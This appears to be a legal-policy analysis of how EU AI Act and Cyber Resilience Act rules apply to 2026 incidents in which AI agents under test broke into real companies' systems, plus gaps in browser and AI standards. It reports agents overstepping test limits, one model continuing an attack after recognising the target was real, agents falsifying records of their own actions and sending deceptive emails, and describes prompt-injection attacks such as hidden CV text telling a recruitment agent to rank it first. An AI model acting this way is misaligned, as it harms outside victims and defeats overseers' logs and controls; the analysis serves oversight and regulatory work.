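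The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, the AI Act relies heavily on logs, and a log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can alter it.

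The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. The three researchers could not read all the material, so they did much of the analysis with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards had been adequate, so an authority deciding whether OpenAI broke the law would have to establish that itself.

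### Similar attacks at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest attacks took place in April.

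In one case, an organisation lost login details and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within an hour. It also used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

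Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic therefore considers the attacks closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is fair for much of what happened, but in one case Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on.

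Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. A Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using access that it treated as allowed under the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Public bodies also run such tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations in its tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The AI Act's duties on model providers do not apply to the Institute, because it is a British public body and did not make either model.

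Neither of the two organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion. If they had been European companies holding personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour period for reporting a breach would have started only when Anthropic contacted them on 27 July.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. This suggests that a large developer can check its past tests quickly once it decides to. Anthropic might not have done the review if OpenAI had said nothing.

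### Whether the AI Act applies before a model is on the market

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

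The European Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until it is retired. The Commission says loss of control is one of the systemic risks that providers must assess.

The Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Under the Act's preamble, providers should evaluate a model in particular before first placing it on the market, which would be an odd requirement if the Act had no force until then.

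The contrary reading is based on the AI Act being a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He says there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

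Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act broadly exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A provider is someone who supplies a model, so a model that a company never supplies to anyone arguably has no provider.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches another company's real servers, as happened with Hugging Face, does not fit this definition well.

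The Commission's view is convincing for a model that later goes on sale, because the provider then has to show that it assessed the risks, including those that arose during development. An attack during testing is evidence of how well it assessed them. The view is much less convincing for a model that a company builds only for its own research. Yet such a model can be more dangerous to outsiders, because the company may run it with fewer safeguards than it would use for a product.

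The Commission has two ways to address this problem. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. If OpenAI built the research model on the same foundation as a product it already sold in the EU, its duties for that product might also cover the research model. The Commission could also investigate GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the EU market in July. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU. An investigation limited to Sol would not cover most of the attack.

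Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", so an attack on a single American company might not qualify. An authority could reply that an agent able to break into one platform could break into many, including European ones, and that the risk is therefore systemic even if the first attack hit only one American company. This seems the better reading, since the duty is to assess possible risks.

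Even if the Act applies, the strongest remedies don't suit a model under test. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures remove products from the market, and a research model isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down one model and moved to another. He thinks regulators should specify what providers must do to prevent further incidents, such as restricting internet access until they have solved the safety problems.

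Other laws do not clearly fill the gap. Breaking into computers is a crime throughout the EU, but hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack these organisations. NIS2 or the GDPR might have required Hugging Face, one of the victims, to protect its own systems, but neither would have required the developer to control its agents.

### What counts as a serious incident

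Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 55 does not define a serious incident. The Act's only definition, in Article 3(49), is written for AI systems. It lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not hacking.

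The Hugging Face attack is therefore hard to classify. It injured nobody and caused no known irreversible disruption. The agents obtained private data, and if some of it was personal, that may have breached the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right. But the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems treats only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights as reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Obtaining "limited" private data would probably not qualify. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property, which depends on whether a compromised server counts as damaged.

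The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is clearer. It adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks, and sets deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Most of its deadlines match those in Article 73, which will apply to high-risk systems:

| What the incident leads to | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
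|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

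OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. A developer that has not signed could argue that only the Act's own definition of a serious incident applies to it, and that a cyberattack with none of the listed consequences does not meet that definition.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack on RubyGems shows how easily that could happen, since the agents may have failed to steal anything. The Act defines incidents by their consequences, so it does not cover a serious attempt that fails. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because near misses often reveal the same weaknesses as accidents, and those involving AI agents probably do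 too.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also filed none on a German-language website that its agents had turned into a message board. By September, the AI Office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but it was independent researchers who had revealed the attack.

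The AI Act did not clearly require the missing RubyGems report, although Soares and Euractiv both say it did. Euractiv itself notes that the Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be. OpenAI may be interpreting the Act narrowly, so that only an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face must be reported.

The Code makes that interpretation harder to defend. Even if OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement when Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September, five days had passed when Euractiv reported on 18 September. OpenAI could still argue that there was no serious breach, because it had not confirmed that its agents exploited anything. But the Code also covers cases in which a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused a breach, and a program running on somebody else's servers without permission would be a good reason for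 suspicion.

It is less clear whether OpenAI should have found the attack earlier. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, and the Code suggests checking outside sources such as media reports and incident databases. A member of the RubyGems security team announced the attack publicly on 12 May, and Willison notes that many of the packages contained the letters "oai". But neither the Act nor the Code expressly requires a company to search its old test records, which is how Anthropic found its three cases.

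The duty to report also does not directly help the victims. Article 55 requires a company to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but does not require it to tell the organisation its agents attacked. RubyGems had to deal with the attack without knowing where it came from, and could have remained unaware even if OpenAI had reported it on time.

In September, OpenAI published a new internal framework meant to speed up reporting of unexpected behaviour by its models. The framework may help, but a company can change its own rules at any time.

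### Three American reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically, using four categories. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assess the Hugging Face attack against these laws.

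Three of the categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack came nowhere near that. The fourth category does not need a victim, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
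- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They are unsure about the first condition, since it was not known in July whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They think the third is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI.

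The August investigation strengthens the case on the first condition, because agents that falsify their own records are using deception, even if mainly to fool an automatic scorer. That scorer was part of OpenAI's test and was meant to check the agents' work. The third condition is still doubtful, although OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Having said that publicly, the company would find it awkward to maintain that the attack demonstrated no materially increased risk.

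This evidence came from an investigation that OpenAI allowed. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is supposed to produce such information, so it makes little sense to require proof of deception before anyone has to report. They propose that developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Developers could send a short notice first and a fuller account later. They would also extend reporting to models that companies use only internally.

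With wider reporting, authorities could receive so many minor reports that they overlook the important ones, and companies might test less thoroughly if every surprising result created paperwork. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum testing standards so that companies can't avoid reporting by not looking for problems. These suggestions are sensible, but a small state agency would still need staff who understood the reports. The three laws currently require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary.

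The EU AI Act's definition sets a lower threshold for harm than the American ones, and it does not require a developer to decide whether its model was being deceptive. But the American laws contain one category that applies before anyone suffers harm, which the AI Act lacks.

### When another law already requires a report

From December 2027, Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for the authorities among its purposes. But the Act is also meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. If the provider of a listed high-risk system has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act only requires it to report breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.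 A similar limit applies to AI in medical devices.

This rule could make reporting under the AI Act depend on who built the agent. Suppose that in 2028 the energy utility's IT agent from the earlier example shuts down a substation and causes serious, irreversible disruption. If the utility bought the agent, the maker is the provider. The maker probably has no NIS2 duties, so it must report the blackout under the AI Act. If the utility built the agent itself, the utility is the provider, and NIS2 already requires it to report significant incidents. In that case, if NIS2 counts as equivalent, the AI authority would receive no report of the blackout under Article 73.

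The cybersecurity authority would still hear about the incident, but a report under NIS2 does not have to mention that an AI agent was involved, as the outage at Amazon showed. An authority could receive several such reports without realising that agents had caused all the incidents. The rule saves companies work, which is valuable for a hospital dealing with an emergency. The rule would do less damage if the cybersecurity authorities had to ask about AI and pass the answers on.

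These limits do not apply to model providers, whose duty comes from Article 55. OpenAI could not have used them to avoid reporting the Hugging Face attack.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single reporting point, a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency where companies would file reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two other laws. The website would send each report to the right authorities. The proposal is part of a separate Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act.

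The proposal would also limit what companies have to report to data protection authorities to breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would extend the deadline from 72 hours to 96. The proposal's list did not include reports of serious incidents under the AI Act, so a provider would still have to send those separately. A single reporting point makes existing duties easier to perform, but it would not have required anyone to report the attack on RubyGems.

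### Enforcement since August

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. That is a small team to investigate an attack that left more than a thousand very long transcripts.

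On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

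By late September the Commission had sent providers its first formal requests for information, covering security, independent testing and monitoring after sale. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin writes that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. One question was whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

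Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says only that it is still assessing the companies' replies. It has asked whether the attacks affected any organisations based in the EU. According to people familiar with the matter, the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Doing so would test its claim that the duties begin with training.

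The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover, but it may be unable to do so for the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face. They took place before its power to fine began on 2 August, and EU law generally does not allow retroactive penalties. The missing RubyGems report might be easier to pursue, because any duty OpenAI had to file it continued after that date.

Anthropic's case shows a difficulty with relying on voluntary disclosure. It searched its records without being asked, published what it found and contacted the victims within days, yet it now faces a possible EU investigation alongside OpenAI. The Commission has good reason to look into both companies, since a break-in does the victim the same harm whether or not the developer is candid about it. But a developer that has not yet checked its old tests may decide it is safer not to, and at present no law clearly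 requires it to.

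## The browser standard that excludes AI agents

An agentic browser contains an AI agent that can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, both released in 2025, are examples. These agents are on the market, unlike the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the usual sequence of standards, conformity assessment and CE marking applies to them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers agentic browsers, but the draft browser standard for the Act excludes them.

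### How the exclusion entered the standard

The standard, EN 304 617, comes from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. In November 2025 the Commission adopted a legal description of browsers that includes "browsers with AI agent integration". In *The Cyber Resilience Act and web browsers*, a talk at the software conference FOSDEM in early 2026, one of the drafters said the group had to cover browsers "including with AI elements". At a March meeting of W3C, the main organisation for web standards, a participant asked whether the definition included agents, and a colleague answered by quoting the Commission's description (minutes, *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617*, 2026).

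The April draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Cybersecurity requirements for web browsers* (2026), repeated that description in its scope clause and made no exception for agents. However, a non-binding annex listed agentic browsers among products with risks that the standard did not treat. The risks were that information could leak to websites or between them, and that the agent could do things the user did not want. The drafters said they left these risks out because a harmonised standard should offer solutions from the generally acknowledged state of the art, "not in areas still rapidly evolving". They added that they might remove the annex if the Commission preferred.

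The scope clause in ETSI's draft of 3 July (2026) still had no exception for agents. In the final draft of 5 August, *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (ETSI, 2026), the clause quotes the Commission's description, which includes agents, and then adds: "Browsers with AI agent integration are out of the scope of the present document". The exclusion had previously been in an optional annex.

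Their reason makes sense given how browsers protect people. The main safeguard, the same-origin policy, stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. The July draft requires this policy and also requires a browser to get the user's express permission before a website can use the camera, location or payment methods.

An agent can defeat the purpose of both rules without breaking either. Suppose a woman is logged in to her bank and asks the agent to deal with her messages on a forum. A post could trick the agent into mentioning her bank balance in a reply. The agent would have moved the information between the sites itself, so no script would have read the bank's data. The agent could also click "allow" when a website requests access to her camera, and it is unclear whether that would count as her express permission. A standard that prescribed a defence against such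 tricks would have given makers credit for a defence that attackers might soon get round.

The exclusion also removed a risk in the July draft, which required browsers with novel features to have security properties that reduce the resulting risks but did not specify those properties. If agents had been in scope, a maker could have passed the ordinary browser tests, pointed to its own security measure for the agent, and claimed a presumption of conformity for the whole product.

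Arguably, the standard should not have left agents out altogether. It could have required well-known basic precautions, such as asking the user before a purchase, without claiming to solve every problem agents raise. The committee may still add these, since the FOSDEM speaker said it could keep improving the standard in later editions. Getting outside advice has been difficult, though. W3C TAG's *Other Spec Review* (2026) shows that a W3C group of web architecture specialists spent months reviewing the drafts, could not submit its comments through ETSI's system, and closed the review in November.

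### The programme of 41 standards

In February 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for 41 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. ETSI (2025) lists 18 product categories in its share of the work.

| Standards | Number | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and risk management | 1 | 30 August 2026 | The Commission was finishing its third assessment in June |
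| Handling of vulnerabilities | 1 | 30 August 2026 | The drafters and the Commission were still settling comments in June |
| General security properties, such as safe default settings | 13 | 30 October 2027 | In development |
| Particular product categories | 26 | 30 October 2026 | Four, on chips and smart cards, were nearly final in June; 17 from ETSI had entered the approval process by August |

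The June entries come from the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). According to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*, ETSI expected the approval process to end between September and November, depending on the standard. ETSI's public consultation on the browser standard closed on 27 October, three days before the deadline, which left almost no time to deal with comments. The Commission must then assess the standard before citing it in the Official Journal. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission had cited none of the 41 standards by 17 August.

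The closest product category to AI agents is probably smart-home assistants, but that category does not fit an agent that ranks job applicants or pays invoices. In June the Commission was preparing a second request for standards, covering products outside the listed categories. It could include a standard for agents, but committees needed well over a year to draft the first set, and the Act's main duties begin in December 2027. At the same meeting, a participant asked whether the Commission could make a request open-ended. An open-ended request might help with agents, because the standards bodies could add new kinds of product without waiting for another request.

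### What the maker of an agentic browser must do

The Cyber Resilience Act classes browsers as important products, which face a stricter conformity assessment than ordinary software. Makers of browsers and other products in the same class can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply a cited harmonised standard. Otherwise they must normally involve an outside body. An early draft of the European Commission's request describes the option of self-assessment as a particular benefit of standards for such products.

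The maker of an agentic browser cannot get that benefit from EN 304 617. From 11 December 2027 it will have to do the following:

- assess the cybersecurity risks of the whole browser, including the agent
- show how the browser meets each essential requirement that applies to it
- have an outside body either examine the browser's design and a sample of the product, or approve and monitor the company's quality system

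The maker of an open-source browser can still assess the product itself if it publishes the technical documentation. A suitable EU cybersecurity certificate, or a specification adopted by the Commission, could also take the standard's place if it covered agents.

The maker can still run the standard's tests on the ordinary parts of its browser and show the results to the outside body as useful evidence. But the results do not create a presumption of conformity, even for encryption that works exactly as it does in a browser without an agent.

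The outside body will have no agreed test for the agent either. One body might require the user to approve every purchase, while another might accept a filter that screens for suspicious instructions. The makers may also have to wait for an appointment. EU countries are supposed to have enough of these bodies by the end of 2026, but participants at the European Commission's June meeting expected more competition for their services.

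The exclusion therefore makes compliance harder, but it is explicit in the scope clause, so a maker that claimed the standard covers agents would be easy to contradict.

A maker could try to avoid assessment by an outside body by selling a plain browser first and adding the agent in an update. The update would probably be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. Selling the agent as a separate browser extension might work better. The browser would keep its presumption of conformity, and the extension might count as ordinary software that its maker can assess alone. The July draft requires browsers to limit extensions to the permissions they declare and to isolate them from one another, but an agent can do a lot of damage with permissions its user has granted. If one company supplied both the browser and the extension, an authority could reasonably treat them as a single product.

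### The rule that carries compliance into the AI Act

A gap is harder to see when compliance with one law counts as compliance with another. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that are also high-risk AI systems. It deems them to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if they meet three conditions:

- The products "fulfil the essential cybersecurity requirements set out in Part I of Annex I", which lists the security properties a product must have.
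- The manufacturer's processes "comply with the essential cybersecurity requirements set out in Part II of Annex I", which deals with vulnerabilities.
- "[T]he achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act "is demonstrated in the EU declaration of conformity issued under this Regulation".

Nannini and colleagues describe the effect more broadly than these conditions allow. They also cite the AI Act's cybersecurity paragraph as 15(4), but it is 15(5). Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Its examples include manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

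Article 12 therefore covers only attacks. If a high-risk agent used valid permissions to delete a live system without any attacker involved, as Kiro did at Amazon, its maker could not rely on Article 12 to answer for the deletion.

Legislators had a good reason for the rule. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a "regulatory jungle" of cybersecurity requirements for AI and says the EU links its laws to spare companies a double burden. A maker that has already secured its login system, updates and stored data should not have to prove that again to a second authority.

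### A recruitment agent that passes the general tests

Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment agent in January 2028, when both laws apply. Employers install it on their own computers, and it reads CVs and emails, ranks applicants and books interviews. It is a high-risk system under the AI Act but an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose listed categories do not include recruitment software.

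The agent passes every test in the general security standards. STAN4CR's *Cyber Resilience Act and Horizontal Standards*, a workshop presentation by one of their drafters, treats generic security requirements and vulnerability handling as separate parts of the work. The example assumes that the Commission has cited the finished standards, that they give this kind of software a presumption of conformity, and that they contain no tests specific to language models. The company signs a declaration that its agent also meets the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act.

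| What goes wrong | Did the general tests examine it? | Does Article 12 treat it as settled? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger logs in and reads the applicants' files | Yes | Yes |
| Someone alters an application on its way to the employer | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker uses a known flaw in an old software component | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the agent to rank it first | No | Yes |
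| Someone sends fake applications to distort what the agent learns | No | Yes |
| An outsider's email persuades the agent to reveal other applicants' details | Only the access controls and encryption | Yes |
| The agent learns from recruiters to reject people with career breaks | No | No |
| The agent deletes the interview calendar while tidying it | No | No |
| Another company's agent mistakenly passes on a false reference | No | No |

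The rule can conceal a gap in the cases of the hidden text, the fake applications and the persuasive email. In each case, the outsider needs no password and exploits no conventional software flaw. Anyone may send an employer a CV, and the agent has to read it to do its job. The general tests never included such an attack, yet the company can present its agent as meeting the AI Act's requirement to resist it.

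If the company's agent passes the tests, it is presumed to meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act that the standards cover. Under Article 12, compliance with that Act then counts as compliance with Article 15(5). An employer who sees only the CE marking cannot tell that the tests were about logins and encryption.

The career-break bias, the deleted calendar and the false reference remain unresolved, because none of them involves an attack on the agent. The company must still address them under the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

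### Whether the maker's own risk assessment is enough

A defender of Article 12 would reply that the company in this example has not met the article's conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act requires every manufacturer to assess the risks of its product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, whatever standards it applies. A recruitment agent is meant to read documents from strangers, so a competent assessment would almost certainly cover hostile CVs.

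The wording of the law supports this. According to the Act's preamble, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. One essential requirement, which the April browser draft reproduces, protects "commands, programs and configuration against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Text in a CV that overrides the employer's instructions fits that description quite well. The declaration condition would also mean very little if a maker could meet it without considering the attacks that Article 15(5) names.

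This reply seems right about the law. If the company never considered hidden text, an authority could argue that Article 12 does not protect the company, regardless of how far a presumption can be rebutted. In that sense, the rule still assigns responsibility to the maker.

Nobody outside the company has to check the assessment. If a high-risk system is an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 refers its cybersecurity assessment to the AI Act's procedure, and for recruitment that means the provider assesses itself. The risk assessment goes into the technical documentation, which an authority normally sees only if it asks. The declaration is usually a page or two that identifies the product, the maker, and the laws and standards it meets. The Act does not specify how such a document can "demonstrate" a level of protection. A company could sign the same declaration whether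 it spent months testing its agent with hostile CVs or copied one sentence from Article 12.

This arrangement looks odd beside the browser standard, whose drafters concluded that the state of the art offered no settled solution for agents that act on web pages. A recruitment agent has much the same weakness, since it too acts on text from strangers. Yet the browser's maker normally needs an outside body to assess its product, while the recruitment agent's maker can declare compliance itself. If a company built the recruitment agent into a browser, Article 12 would keep the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for the cybersecurity part. An outside body would then have to examine the agent's defences, even though the move to a browser would not itself make applicants safer or less safe.

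A technical standard could supply the missing tests. CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15(5). According to a 2025 timetable published by the Council of the EU, the first mature drafts of the AI Act standards were expected by the end of that year, but this one was still in development in October 2026. Even a thorough prEN 18282 might not reach every high-risk agent, because a maker that uses Article 12 can satisfy Article 15(5) through the general security standards and never apply prEN 18282. The company in the example would be sensible to use it for its risk assessment anyway, but no law would require this.

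### Cybersecurity certificates

The AI Act has a similar rule in Article 42(2). A high-risk AI system with a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference, and only "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements.

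This limit is clearer than anything in Article 12. The first EU certification scheme, EUCC, grew out of testing products such as smart cards. Evaluators check a product against a defined set of security claims. If the recruitment agent's claims covered only logins and encryption, its certificate would create no presumption about hidden text in a CV. An authority could compare those claims with Article 15(5) and see what was missing.

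The two rules could eventually combine in a less transparent way. In June the European Commission was working out when an EUCC certificate should create a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act. Once certificates do, a maker might use one to show compliance with that Act and then rely on Article 12 to satisfy the AI Act. The explicit limit in Article 42(2) would not apply, so the outcome would depend on how strictly authorities read the condition about the declaration.

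The Commission could soon clarify that condition. At the June meeting it said it was preparing guidance on how the two Acts interact on security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting, and hoped to adopt it by the end of 2026. The guidance could ask makers that rely on Article 12 to list in the declaration which AI-specific attacks they tested and how. A maker that had already done the tests could add the list in an afternoon, and an authority could quickly see if a test with a hostile CV was missing.

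## The first AI Act standard and what conformity with it proves

The recruitment agent example had to assume that the Commission had cited the general security standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, but the AI Act already has one cited standard, EN 18286. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities through which a company keeps its AI systems within the law. A company can follow all of it and still sell an agent that deletes calendars or rejects people for career breaks, because the standard is about how the company works. The standards on how its agent should behave are unfinished.

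### Approval, publication and citation

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Complying with it did not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, records that the Commission's decision to cite the standard took effect on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. The European Parliament's October date for the standard's publication is therefore the date of its citation.

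Providers of recruitment agents have no quality management duty under the AI Act until December 2027, so the presumption is of no use to them before then. The early citation still helps them, because a small company may need many months to write the procedures and train its staff.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is right that the standard gives companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. But it also says that the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's June announcement promised consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", but whether they get them depends on what each provider does with its new procedures.

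### What a provider has to do

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), shows in detail what the committee intended. The committee could change the draft after the public consultation, and it changed at least the scope. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the published standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, a limit the draft's scope did not contain.

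Under the draft, a provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its systems and assign responsibility for meeting them to named roles. For each essential requirement, it chooses how to comply, such as by following a cited standard or using its own technical solution. It must also plan its tests, assess its suppliers, monitor the system after sale and investigate serious incidents. Managers review all of this at planned intervals.

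The draft does not mention AI agents, but several of its clauses would apply to what an agent does. This table applies them to the recruitment agent.

| What the recruitment agent does | What the draft asks of its provider | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It learns to reject people with career breaks | A procedure for identifying and reviewing unintended changes | Which test would reveal the change, and how often to run it |
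| It accepts a false reference from another company's agent | Monitoring that considers interaction with other AI systems, where relevant | Whether the agent should verify such messages |
| It deletes the interview calendar while tidying it | Tests with documented limits for acceptable results | Whether any test has to involve deletion |
| It uses an online service that it found by itself | Control over services from outside suppliers | How to control a supplier that nobody chose |

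The clauses on change suit agents better than one might expect from a management standard. They cover unintended changes as well as planned ones, and require technical documentation that reflects every version of the product. A provider that wants to approve future changes in advance can describe them in that documentation, including their cumulative effect. That would partly address the problem of many small changes that each look harmless. But this advice is optional, and the draft contains no instruction to save copies of the agent's memory, without which a provider may be unable to show what changed.

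The clause on suppliers could affect an agent's design more. A provider must ensure and document that outside services "remain within the control of its quality management system". It must also set criteria for choosing suppliers and monitor their performance. A provider could hardly do this for a service that its agent discovered during a task, so the simplest way to comply would be to limit the agent to approved tools.

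Most of the other clauses leave the difficult choices to the provider. The draft requires tests to have "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", but sets none. One company could accept an error rate of 3 percent and another 8 percent, and an auditor using this standard would mainly check that each had recorded its limit, justified it and tested against it. That is reasonable for a standard that has to suit both medical software and exam marking, but it means the limits for a particular kind of system have to come from somewhere else.

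The draft also gets one of the Act's deadlines wrong. It gives providers 15 days to report any serious incident that involves neither a death nor critical infrastructure, but Article 73 of the Act allows only two days if the incident is a widespread infringement. If the recruitment agent discriminated against applicants in several countries, a provider that followed the draft could report on the tenth day and be eight days late. The committee may have corrected the error before publication. If it did not, the standard would probably not excuse the provider, because the draft's claimed coverage includes the duty to have a reporting procedure but not Article 73 itself.

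### How far the presumption reaches

Article 40 of the AI Act limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a cited standard covers. Many harmonised standards, including the draft of EN 18286, set out this coverage in Annex ZA, which matches their clauses to the provisions of the law. An authority checking how far a provider can rely on the presumption starts with this annex.

The draft annex of EN 18286 covers three parts of the AI Act:

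- most of Article 17, on quality management
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date

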